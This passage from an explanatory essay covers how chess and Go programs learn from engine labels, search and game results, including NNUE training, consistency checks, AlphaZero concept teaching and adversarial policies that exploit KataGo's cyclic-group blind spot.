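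One fault came from how the researchers converted the scores. They counted every forced checkmate as 100%, so a checkmate in three moves scored the same as a checkmate in five. The model could therefore switch between winning plans without completing any, which is why it needed Stockfish's help to finish games. More labels of the same kind would not have fixed this.

A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The model's input is the current position without the moves that led to it, so the model cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time. The same move from the same position might turn a win into a draw in one game and be excellent in another. A larger network or a perfect teacher would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to distinguish the two cases. The researchers added a rule that sets a move's value to 50% if it would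 cause an immediate draw by repetition, but the model still could not anticipate such a draw several moves ahead.

### Finding an expert's errors without a stronger judge

In one of the games that the human players studied, the model gave up a rook for a knight and evaluated its own side as better, but its evaluation changed on the next move. One of the two evaluations had to be wrong, which was clear even without a stronger player to check them.

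Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela and Stockfish. They tested four rules:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
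- **Position mirroring.** If White and Black exchange their positions and the turn passes to the other side, the player to move should have the same prospects as before.
- **Recommended moves.** If the engine plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

The researchers used 200,000 artificial positions for the board transformations and 400,000 positions from master games for each of the other rules. Leela used 400 search steps per position, and Stockfish searched enough to play at the same strength. The evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 is as large as the gap between an even game and an expected score of 75%.

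| Rule | Leela, difference above 0.1 | Leela, above 0.5 | Stockfish, above 0.1 | Stockfish, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced moves | 0.4% | 0.01% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Board transformations | 6.1% | 0.09% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Position mirroring | 0.07% | under 0.01% | 15.3% | 0.9% |
| Recommended moves | 2.6% | 0.03% | 15.8% | 1.1% |

(The Stockfish figures are for the version with a neural network. They are not directly comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish treats a game as certainly won or lost much sooner, which exaggerates the differences.)

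Serious failures were rare. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

Fluri and colleagues found more failures when they looked for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions that produce the largest disagreements. With 1,600 search steps, the evaluations of a position and its rotated or reflected version differed by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of randomly sampled cases, compared with 0.08% to 0.2% of cases when they used the algorithm.

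Search makes an engine more consistent. Without search, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in 11.2% of positions. The share fell to 0.2% with 400 search steps and 0.03% with 3,200. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) confirmed earlier reports that Stockfish's evaluations contradict each other when it looks only 10 half-moves ahead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same replication found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper and the positions came from real games.

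Hu and colleagues ran similar checks on six general-purpose language models, which did far worse. On 500 positions and their rotated copies, even the most consistent model scored the two versions within three pawns of each other only 10.6% of the time.

These checks show that at least one of two judgements is wrong, but not which one. They also miss any error that the expert makes consistently. The master who overvalues bishops will overvalue them just as much on a mirrored board, and so will pass the test.

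### Chess without search since ChessBench

Soon after DeepMind first published its results, the Leela Chess Zero developers compared the 270-million-parameter model with their own networks in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). Their newest transformer solved more of the hardest puzzles, even though it picked its moves in one step while DeepMind's model scored every legal move.

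Monroe and colleagues confirmed this advantage in full games. The Leela version of their Chessformer, which has 191 million parameters, reached a rating of 2374 when it picked moves in one step, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's model. It needs less than 2% as much computation per move as DeepMind's model. When it scored every legal move instead, it reached 2466.

Chessformer's teacher was an earlier Leela network that searched 600 steps per move. The labels recorded how much of the search went to each move, so the student learned from a full distribution over moves, as Ruoss and colleagues had suggested. The result is encouraging for soft labels, but Chessformer's design is also much better suited to the chessboard, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

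Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is still the wrong goal for a player that will not search. The amount of search a move receives only roughly indicates how good it is. The training games also come from a player that searches, so the student gets little practice in the positions that its own weaker play leads to. They therefore had Chessformer play against itself and learn from the results and its own evaluations of the positions it reached. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8. This figure may slightly overstate the gain, since they picked that version from many.

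Their analysis also suggests that not all of the network's mistakes come from a lack of capacity. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the winning move was its second choice. They cite an earlier study of a smaller Leela network, in which the middle layers often found the winning move and the final layer replaced it with a safer one. But making the network better at puzzles does not necessarily make it a better player. Training a version on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating by 258 points.

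In October 2026, Badanin compared many recent models by having them play the same weakened Stockfish. DeepMind's three models were the strongest without search, with ratings from 2403 to 2584, although the test did not include Leela. Maia-3, the best model that had learned from human games, reached 2271, and the version of ChessFormer with a cap of 1500 reached 1733. These models differ in size and design as well as in their teachers, but their order is consistent with a stronger teacher producing a stronger learner.

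Search still makes chess programs much stronger. A program that uses Stockfish to choose among Maia-3's suggested moves scored above 3000 in the same test. In DeepMind's tournament, Leela's rating was 566 points higher with 400 search steps than with its policy network alone.

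## Stockfish's neural network, trained on engine evaluations

DeepMind's transformer learned from Stockfish's scores, played without search and finished 412 Elo points below Stockfish. A much smaller network, also trained on engine scores, made Stockfish itself stronger. In August 2020 it replaced Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, and the program gained about 90 Elo points. Stockfish uses this network in its search, and the scores from that search can be used to train the next network.

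### A small network in place of a formula

Until 2020, Stockfish's static evaluation was a formula that combined chess concepts chosen by experts. Its developers tuned it on Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games between versions of the program. The evaluation had to be fast, because the search calls it millions of times a second. In their match, Stockfish 8 examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero, with its large network, examined 80,000.

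In 2018 Yu Nasu designed a network fast enough for this kind of search and used it for shogi (Japanese chess). Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, explains how this "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, works. Its input is a list of 81,920 yes-or-no facts, such as "own king on e1, own knight on c3", half of them from each player's side. The first layer adds up the weights for the true facts. When a knight moves, one fact in each half becomes false and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one set of weights and adds another instead of recomputing the totals. Three tiny layers then turn the totals into a score in centipawns. The network has about 10.5 million weights, nearly all in the first layer, and each position uses only a small part of them.

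The network was still slower than the formula. On Klein's computer, Stockfish 11 examined about 7.5 million positions a second, and Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, examined about 4.6 million. The new evaluation had to be good enough to make up for searching fewer positions.

The Stockfish team tested this by playing the two evaluations against each other. Over 60,000 games, with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, the network version was 92.8 Elo points stronger (±2.1), a score of 63.0%. Over 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, it was 89.5 points stronger (±2.0). Both sides had the same time on the clock, so these figures already include the effect of the network's slower evaluation.

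### Why the labels are better than the evaluation behind them

In the January 2026 forum discussion *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation*, Radu raised the obvious objection that a network trained on a set of scores cannot become better than those scores allow. One reply was that the scores come from a search, so they can be better than the evaluation the search used.

Suppose an evaluation only counts material. Material is level, but a black pawn is attacking White's queen and it is Black's move. The static evaluation is zero. Searching one half-move ahead (one move by one player) shows that Black can take the queen, so the searched score is about nine pawns in Black's favour. A network that learns to give the original position this score will account for the threat without any search. When Stockfish then searches eight half-moves ahead with the new network, it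 can detect such a threat in the final position, whereas with the old evaluation it would have had to search a ninth half-move.

The effect can build up over several rounds. Write V₀ for the original evaluation, and S₈(V) for the score that comes from searching eight half-moves ahead and applying V to the final positions. A network that learned its labels perfectly would be

V₁ = S₈(V₀)

If V₁ then supplies the evaluations for a second round of labels, the next network is

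V₂ = S₈(V₁) = S₈(S₈(V₀)) = S₁₆(V₀)

After k rounds, the network would give, without searching, the score that the original evaluation could give only with a search 8k half-moves deep. With enough rounds, every line would reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the score and the original evaluation no longer matters. This is an idealization, because real searches skip some moves and follow others further, and no small network can learn its labels perfectly. But it shows how a learner can, in principle, surpass its first teacher.

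The clearest example of how much search adds comes from Go. Klein reports that the largest version of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, was rated 5185 with search and 3055 when it played the move its network ranked highest.

Experiments by the Leela team suggest that a teacher needs some such advantage over its student. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, Cyanogenoid trained a small chess network to match a larger one. The student's error in predicting moves was 1.546, about halfway between the teacher's 1.496 and the 1.591 of a similar small network trained without a teacher. When the teacher was the same size as the student, the student learned quickly but ended up no better than the teacher, and perhaps slightly worse. Cyanogenoid proposed creating the advantage by search, since a network that has explored 800 positions should be a stronger teacher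 than the same network looking at one.

The positions where search changes the score most may also be the most useful for training. In 2021, a contributor to *NNUE training set generation*, a discussion Apostol started, reported that the best recent Stockfish networks had trained on Leela's games mixed with a special collection of positions whose static and searched scores disagreed.

### Which evaluation taught the first networks

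*Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* (Desevac, 2020) reposts the training instructions that Nodchip, who developed the first training tools for Stockfish's network, published in May 2020. In the first round, Stockfish scored ten million positions by searching to depth 8 (roughly eight half-moves) with its original handcrafted evaluation. A network that started with random weights learned from those scores. In later rounds, Stockfish searched with the latest network to produce new labels, and training continued from there.

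The handcrafted evaluation was therefore the first expert in Nodchip's method, but it may not have produced the labels for the network that won the August tests. Stockfish's announcement credits that network to a contributor called sergiovieri and describes the labels only as evaluations at moderate search depth, which could have come from the handcrafted evaluation or an earlier network.

The tests show that the network evaluated positions better than the formula when both were used with the same search, but not that the network by itself was better than its labels. A static evaluation that matched a depth-8 search would be remarkable, but Stockfish only needed better scores at the end of its own, much deeper search.

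Nodchip's instructions gave equal weight to a position's searched score and to the result of the game it came from, so networks trained this way learned from game results as well as from the first expert.

### Errors that the search cannot reach

A search corrects a mistaken evaluation only if the consequences of the mistake appear before the search stops. In June 2020, a user of an early network complained that it kept giving up its queen for a lesser piece. In a second thread, called *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)*, ChickenLogic (2020), who had trained the network as a test, suspected that the problem came from the labels, which were produced by searches to only depth 4. If a move's bad consequences appear only on the sixth half-move, a depth-4 search will usually miss them, and the label won't reflect them.

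Deeper labels fix that kind of error, but not one that affects all the final positions alike. If the evaluation overrates bishops in blocked positions, as the chess master did, and the bishop stays on the board throughout the search, every final position is too high by the same amount, b. Choosing the best of them does not help, because

max(x + b, y + b) = max(x, y) + b

and the same is true when the opponent chooses the lowest score. The label contains the full error b, the network learns it, and the next round of labels contains it again. If the search does include a chance to exchange the bishop, the error makes the exchange look worse than it is.

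Klein describes a 2008 game that the engine Rybka lost to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura because of such an error. Rybka had more material, but the position was blocked and the extra material was of no use. Rybka's evaluation still had it ahead, so it avoided a draw by repetition and eventually made a bad move.

Klein also tested several versions of Stockfish on positions from a game that Stockfish 8 had lost to AlphaZero. In one endgame, Stockfish 8 rated the position equal and Stockfish 11 put White ahead by a quarter of a pawn. Stockfish 12, with its network, put White ahead by 1.04 pawns, and White won the game. But in an earlier position, Stockfish 12 chose the same rook move as the earlier versions with handcrafted evaluation and rated the position equal. Stockfish 14 evaluated that move as a blunder that left White a full pawn ahead. These positions are a biased sample, since they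 come from a game that Stockfish 8 misjudged, but they suggest that the first official network had lost some of the old errors and kept others.

Repeating the loop can also introduce new errors. Each network learns its labels imperfectly, and a search tends to pick positions the network overrates, so those mistakes can enter the next labels and grow. Connor McMonigle, a chess programmer who answered Apostol's questions, wrote that training on evaluations alone becomes unstable after a few rounds. Mixing in game results allows many more rounds.

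### Mixing the expert's score with the result

The program that trains Stockfish's networks has a setting called lambda (λ) that controls this mixture. In *lightning module*, the part of the code that calculates the training targets, the formula is essentially:

target = λ × (expected score according to the search) + (1 − λ) × (game result)

The network learns only from search evaluations when λ = 1 and only from game results when λ = 0. The value of λ can also change gradually during training.

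Suppose White is a bishop ahead, but Black has built a fortress, a defensive position that White cannot break into. The search gives White an advantage of 2.3 pawns. By the conversion that ChessBench uses, which differs a little from the one in Stockfish's trainer, this is an expected score of 0.70. The game is drawn, which counts as 0.5. With λ = 0.8, the target is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

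If the search always gives such fortresses 0.70 and the games always end in draws, the network learns a value of about 0.66. Its error is about 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the search. In general, a fraction λ of the expert's bias remains.

The game's result adds information from beyond the search. A depth-8 search of the fortress finds an extra bishop and no immediate way to lose it, but the game continues for another fifty moves without the bishop leading to a win.

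The cost is noise, because a player can lose a good position by blundering thirty moves later. With bias b and noise σ as before, and n similar positions to average over,

expected squared error = λ²b² + (1 − λ)²σ²/n

In an even position where White wins 30% of games, draws 40% and loses 30%, σ is about 0.39. With a bias of 0.2 and 100 similar positions, the best value of λ would be about 0.04, so training should give the expert almost no weight.

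Stockfish's developers found that a much higher λ worked better. In *Leela data worth +20 elo* (2022), one of them, Tomasz Sobczyk, told Schröder and others that the best λ was about 0.8 for a mixture of Stockfish and Leela data. With Stockfish's own data, any value below 1 had worked less well, possibly because the game results in that data were so noisy. The formula also assumes that the bias is large and the results are unbiased. In most positions the expert's bias is probably much smaller than 0.2, but λ is the same for all of them. Game results depend on who is playing. If both sides search to depth 8 and neither can see a winning attack, the game will make the defender's position look safe.

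The developers later also used game results to filter the training data. The trainer skipped positions at random, and skipped more of them where the result disagreed with the evaluation. This helped slightly with Leela's data, and the best λ rose to 1. The method discards positions from games that a late blunder decided, but it must also discard some positions that the expert misjudged, like the drawn fortress. The improvement suggests that blunders were the more common cause of disagreement.

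Recorded game results can also be wrong. While the current trainer was being developed, gladius reported in *Pytorch NNUE training* a bug in the recorded outcomes that cast doubt on every experiment with λ below 1. Leela's developers correct some of their results with endgame databases, which contain the exact outcome of every position with only a few pieces. When a training game reaches such a position, their software replaces the recorded outcome with the correct one and applies it to earlier positions too, as Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) explains. This removes the effect of blunders made after the game reaches a position in the database, but not of earlier ones.

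### AlphaGo Zero and the human teacher

A program can also learn from the start without an outside expert. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of Go. DeepMind (2017) described it as free of the limits of human knowledge. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

Like AlphaZero, it guides its search with a network's probability p for each move and value v for the position. The share of the search that each move receives becomes its label, π. The value is trained on the result of the game, z. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the network minimises

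(z − v)² − Σ π log p

AlphaGo Zero's network learns moves from its own search, as Stockfish's network learns scores from search, but it learns to evaluate positions entirely from game results. This corresponds to setting λ = 0 in Stockfish's training. Each round produced 25,000 games, and a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them.

To see what human games would have taught the same kind of network, DeepMind trained another one on the moves of strong players from KGS, a Go server. Klein summarises the comparison, in which both networks played with the same search:

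| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| First hours of training | Stronger | Weaker |
| After about 20 hours | Weaker | Stronger |
| Final rating | About 3500 | Over 4000 |
| Predicting the winner of professional games | Better at first | Better after about 15 hours |
| Predicting the moves of human experts | Better throughout | Worse throughout |

A 500-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95%, so the network that was better at predicting experts' moves was a much weaker player. Expert moves are good labels for a beginner, which is why the human-trained network improved so quickly. But some of those moves are mistakes by the standards of a stronger player, and a network can predict them correctly only by learning to make the same mistakes.

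The comparison does not show that human knowledge itself was harmful. The human-trained network learned the moves people played in a fixed set of games, while the self-play network had a steady supply of new games and labels from a search that improved along with it. A network that started from human games and then entered the same loop might have done just as well. Stockfish's history suggests this, since its loop began with an evaluation that people had written.

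Leela follows AlphaZero's version of this method. Leela's developers considered training less on game results and more on searched values. Cyanogenoid recommended averaging the two, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Training only on searched values could create a feedback loop in which the network's values gradually became meaningless, and a limited search could miss anything beyond its horizon.

### Leela as a second expert

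In June 2021, Stockfish adopted a default network trained on data from Leela's self-play games. The training data for Stockfish 14, which followed soon afterwards, combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. Leela labelled most of the positions, according to McMonigle.

The evidence on how much this helped is rather thin. JWmer (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724*, reports that the first Leela-trained network beat the previous default by 3.6 Elo points (±3.3) in 10,000 fast games and by 2.7 (±2.4) in 10,000 slower ones. The programmer Dietrich Kappe later wrote in the discussion with Schröder that a test by the Stockfish team had found mixed data to be worth 20 points more than Stockfish data alone. JWmer's figures compare a new network with the best one available at the time, whereas Kappe's compares two sources of data. Stockfish 14 won four times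 as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 13 (a pair is normally two games from the same opening with the colours reversed), but it also had a larger network and other improvements.

The gain may come from differences between the two engines' errors. Stockfish examines a huge number of positions with a small network, and Leela examines far fewer with a large one. Suppose that in some kind of position Stockfish overrates White's expected score by 0.10 and Leela underrates it by 0.04. A network trained on equal numbers of both labels will be off by 0.03, less than either engine. But if Leela also overrates White's score, by 0.04, the network will be off by 0.07, and training on Leela's labels alone would have been better.

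A second expert is unlikely to help if it learned its errors from the first. Kappe had trained a network called Night Nurse on games played by another network, Bad Gyal, and used Night Nurse to generate more training data. Every mixture of the two networks' data produced a worse network than Bad Gyal's data alone. Night Nurse had presumably learned many of Bad Gyal's errors and added some of its own.

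The simpler explanation for Stockfish's gain is that Leela's labels were better, and Sobczyk suspected that Stockfish's data was of lower quality. Networks did best when they trained on Stockfish's data first and the mixture afterwards. Sobczyk called it a mystery why using the mixture from the beginning was worse. If the gain came only from the engines' opposite errors, the order of training should make little difference.

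### From Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 19

For a while, Stockfish kept its old formula for positions where a quick material count seemed good enough. Klein says this was worth another 20 Elo points. Stockfish 16.1 removed the formula, so the program's first expert no longer directly affected its play. Leela's role as a teacher kept growing. When they released Stockfish 17, the developers described Leela's data as essential to training the networks.

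Stockfish 18 used a training process that could handle more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and it gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17. It also made heavier use of correction history, which adjusts the static evaluation according to what the search has already found. For example, if the evaluation has repeatedly been too high in similar positions, the program can lower it in the next one. The developers say that this and other changes to the search made Stockfish significantly better at judging fortresses. Because the adjustment happens during the game, it can reduce an error that the network has already learned, but only if the search finds some evidence of the error.

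For Stockfish 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions, and the release gained up to another 44 points. This gain counts against the idea that Stockfish benefits mainly from having two experts with different errors, although the release also changed the network's design and training. If Leela consistently misjudges some kind of position, the training data no longer includes Stockfish's own scores to offset the mistake.

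## Superhuman Go and chess programs: what people learn from them and a flaw they share

People also learn from programs that are stronger than they are. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. By the end of 2017, Go professionals could study with other superhuman programs, and the professionals' play improved. Chess grandmasters have since learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. But the Go programs share a serious error, so checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

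### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured the change using 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They took only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from programs. For every move, a superhuman program called KataGo picked its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The quality of the professional's move is

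quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the professional's move)

so a move that gives away three percentage points scores 97%. After allowing for differences between players, the researchers found that quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

They also measured how early each game departed from every earlier game in the database. Over the decades this point moved later, as the database filled up with known sequences. After 2016 it suddenly moved earlier. The quality of these new moves improved more than the quality of familiar ones, as the study's regression shows:

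| Quality compared with familiar moves before 2016–17 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 points |
| New moves | −0.61 points | +0.50 points |

Before superhuman Go programs appeared, departing from known sequences of moves lowered a professional's winning chances by about 0.6 points, compared with about 0.1 afterwards. The programs may have encouraged players to try moves they had traditionally avoided, but the study can't establish that novelty caused the improvement.

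Players might simply have memorised the programs' openings. To check, the researchers removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations also showed it, as did moves 21 to 50. The result for moves 21 to 50 is the most convincing, because 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before by move 21, and a memorised answer is unlikely to exist. Removing matching moves is a weaker check, because a player who had memorised KataGo's second choice, or a different program's first choice, would still show an improvement.

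The quality score comes from KataGo, which is also one of the programs that professionals study, so an error learned from KataGo would count as an improvement. Since KataGo is much stronger than any professional, most of the rise in the score surely reflects better play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its network had developed many of the concepts people use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts people don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all been world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

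They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with a worse line from the same search. The network turns every position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a direction v in which the preferred line scored at least as high as the worse one at every step t:

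v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(worse, t)

Many directions satisfy this inequality, so they chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero, and treated it as a candidate concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

The team tested each candidate concept by teaching it to an early version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the finished version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This student trained on the finished version's move probabilities for some of these positions, and the team then tested it on the others. They kept a concept only if this taught the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The tests also showed that a well-chosen set of labels can teach efficiently, because the student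 quickly reached a level on these positions that AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further rounds of self-play training to reach.

A second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Together, the two filters kept about 17 of every thousand candidates.

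Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
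| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. After training on this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

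Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because with three concepts unchanged and two worse, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

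The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves in puzzles of this kind, and that some of the later puzzles may have been easier. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

An explanation in words might teach more than a sequence of moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models write small programs that each detect one idea in a position, such as an advanced pawn that nothing can stop. They kept the ideas that occurred more often in winning positions than in losing ones, and used them to explain why Stockfish rated one move above another. Fifteen titled players chose these explanations over ones the same models wrote directly in 59.9% of comparisons, but the margin of error includes 50%.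 The study didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's play.

### Equal for the engine but not for people

AlphaZero's move may be best only for a player who can follow it up as well as AlphaZero can. A grandmaster who finds the provoking bishop move but then misses the queen sacrifice might have done better with the natural move.

In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) measured a similar effect in ordinary games. Park selected 1,661 opening positions that Lichess players often reached and that Stockfish 18 rated as equal to within a tenth of a pawn. These positions occurred about 16 million times in the October 2025 games that Park analysed. For each position, Park compared White's actual score with the score expected from the players' ratings.

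Some positions favoured White and others favoured Black. The typical difference was about 1.8 percentage points, or roughly 12 Elo points. To rule out chance, Park divided the players' accounts into two groups and measured each position separately in both. The slope between the two sets of measurements would be 1 if a position's advantage carried over fully from the first group to the second, and 0 if it didn't carry over at all. It was 0.69, even among positions from the same family of openings, and rose to 0.94 for the most popular positions. The pattern appeared again in games from June 2026.

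A simple case shows how a correct evaluation can mislead. Suppose Black can keep a position equal only by finding one difficult reply. An engine always finds it, so the engine's label for White's expected score is 0.50. Human players find it 80% of the time, and when they miss it White scores 0.65. White's expected score between humans is

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

A stronger engine would also give 0.50, because that label is correct for players who don't miss the reply. Results from players at the learner's level would give 0.53, which is more useful for choosing an opening against similar opponents. But that number becomes wrong as the players improve, and a learner who relies on it may never learn the reply.

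Park also found that the side with the worse results spent longer thinking, which fits the idea that its moves were harder to find. Alternatively, people who choose a particular opening may know it better than their ratings suggest. Park's data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a follow-up study will assign positions to players at random.

### The cyclic-group error

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point that touches it. A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside. KataGo wrongly treats large rings as almost impossible to capture.

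Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in their games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first faced early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

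A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when it would lose under the computer scoring rules. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found the cyclic attack. In this attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
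|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 steps | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million steps | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million steps | 72% | 50 |

(KataGo had the protection against early passing in the first two rows only.)

With 4,096 search steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million, it takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary searched only 600 steps and was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

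The adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the research team, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. So the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the novice. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because Elo gives each player a single strength against all opponents.

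KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game that it goes on to lose, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. Search helps only a little, probably because nearly every line ends with the network still rating the ring as safe until the capture is close. In chess, search likewise cannot correct the overrating of a bishop that stays on the board in every line.

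### Why agreement among programs is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues also played their adversary against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training it against either. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to novices, especially since it was still choosing moves by predicting KataGo's replies. Human players have since used the attack to beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt.

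Because these programs have different weights and learned from different games, someone who asked all of them about a ring might reasonably take their agreement as strong evidence that the ring was safe. But they share the error, so a vote among them would not correct it.

The open-source programs all learned by playing against themselves, much as AlphaZero did. This makes game results less likely to reveal the error. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, the side with the ring will usually keep it, so the results will make rings look safe.

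Human games would not have supplied many corrections either. Large cyclic groups rarely occur in them, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023). For the same reason, professionals who study with KataGo have had little opportunity to pick up this error. They also know how to tell whether a group of any shape, including a ring, is in danger, which protects them from the error. A network that starts with random weights lacks that knowledge.

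### A human who learned to exploit the flaw

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without computer help. *Human games* records that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo then the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, too, when each searched 100,000 steps per move.

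Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games clearly overstate Pelrine's strength as a player. By the Elo formula, that score would put Pelrine about 460 points above the program. The attack works because the program fails to defend a ring that most human players would defend, so it would add little to Pelrine's results against people. A learner can therefore outscore an expert by finding where the expert fails, while remaining much weaker everywhere else.

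Pelrine learned about the flaw from an adversary that plays worse Go than he does, not from KataGo. People had practiced against KataGo and taken its advice since 2019, apparently without noticing the flaw. An expert's ordinary games are unlikely to reveal an error that its usual opponents never provoke. A much weaker player can find such errors if it looks only for them, and its games provide corrections that more of the expert's own games would not.

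### Attempts to train the flaw away

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding these corrections in December 2022. He started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. He later added other positions that players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against a KataGo network that searched only 32 steps per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

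In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More cyclic positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
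| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence made the attack harder. With 65,536 search steps, the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the adversary that beat it 65% of the time at 4,096 steps, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But another adversary exploited a different weakness in that network, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. This attack won 91% of games at 512 search steps but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

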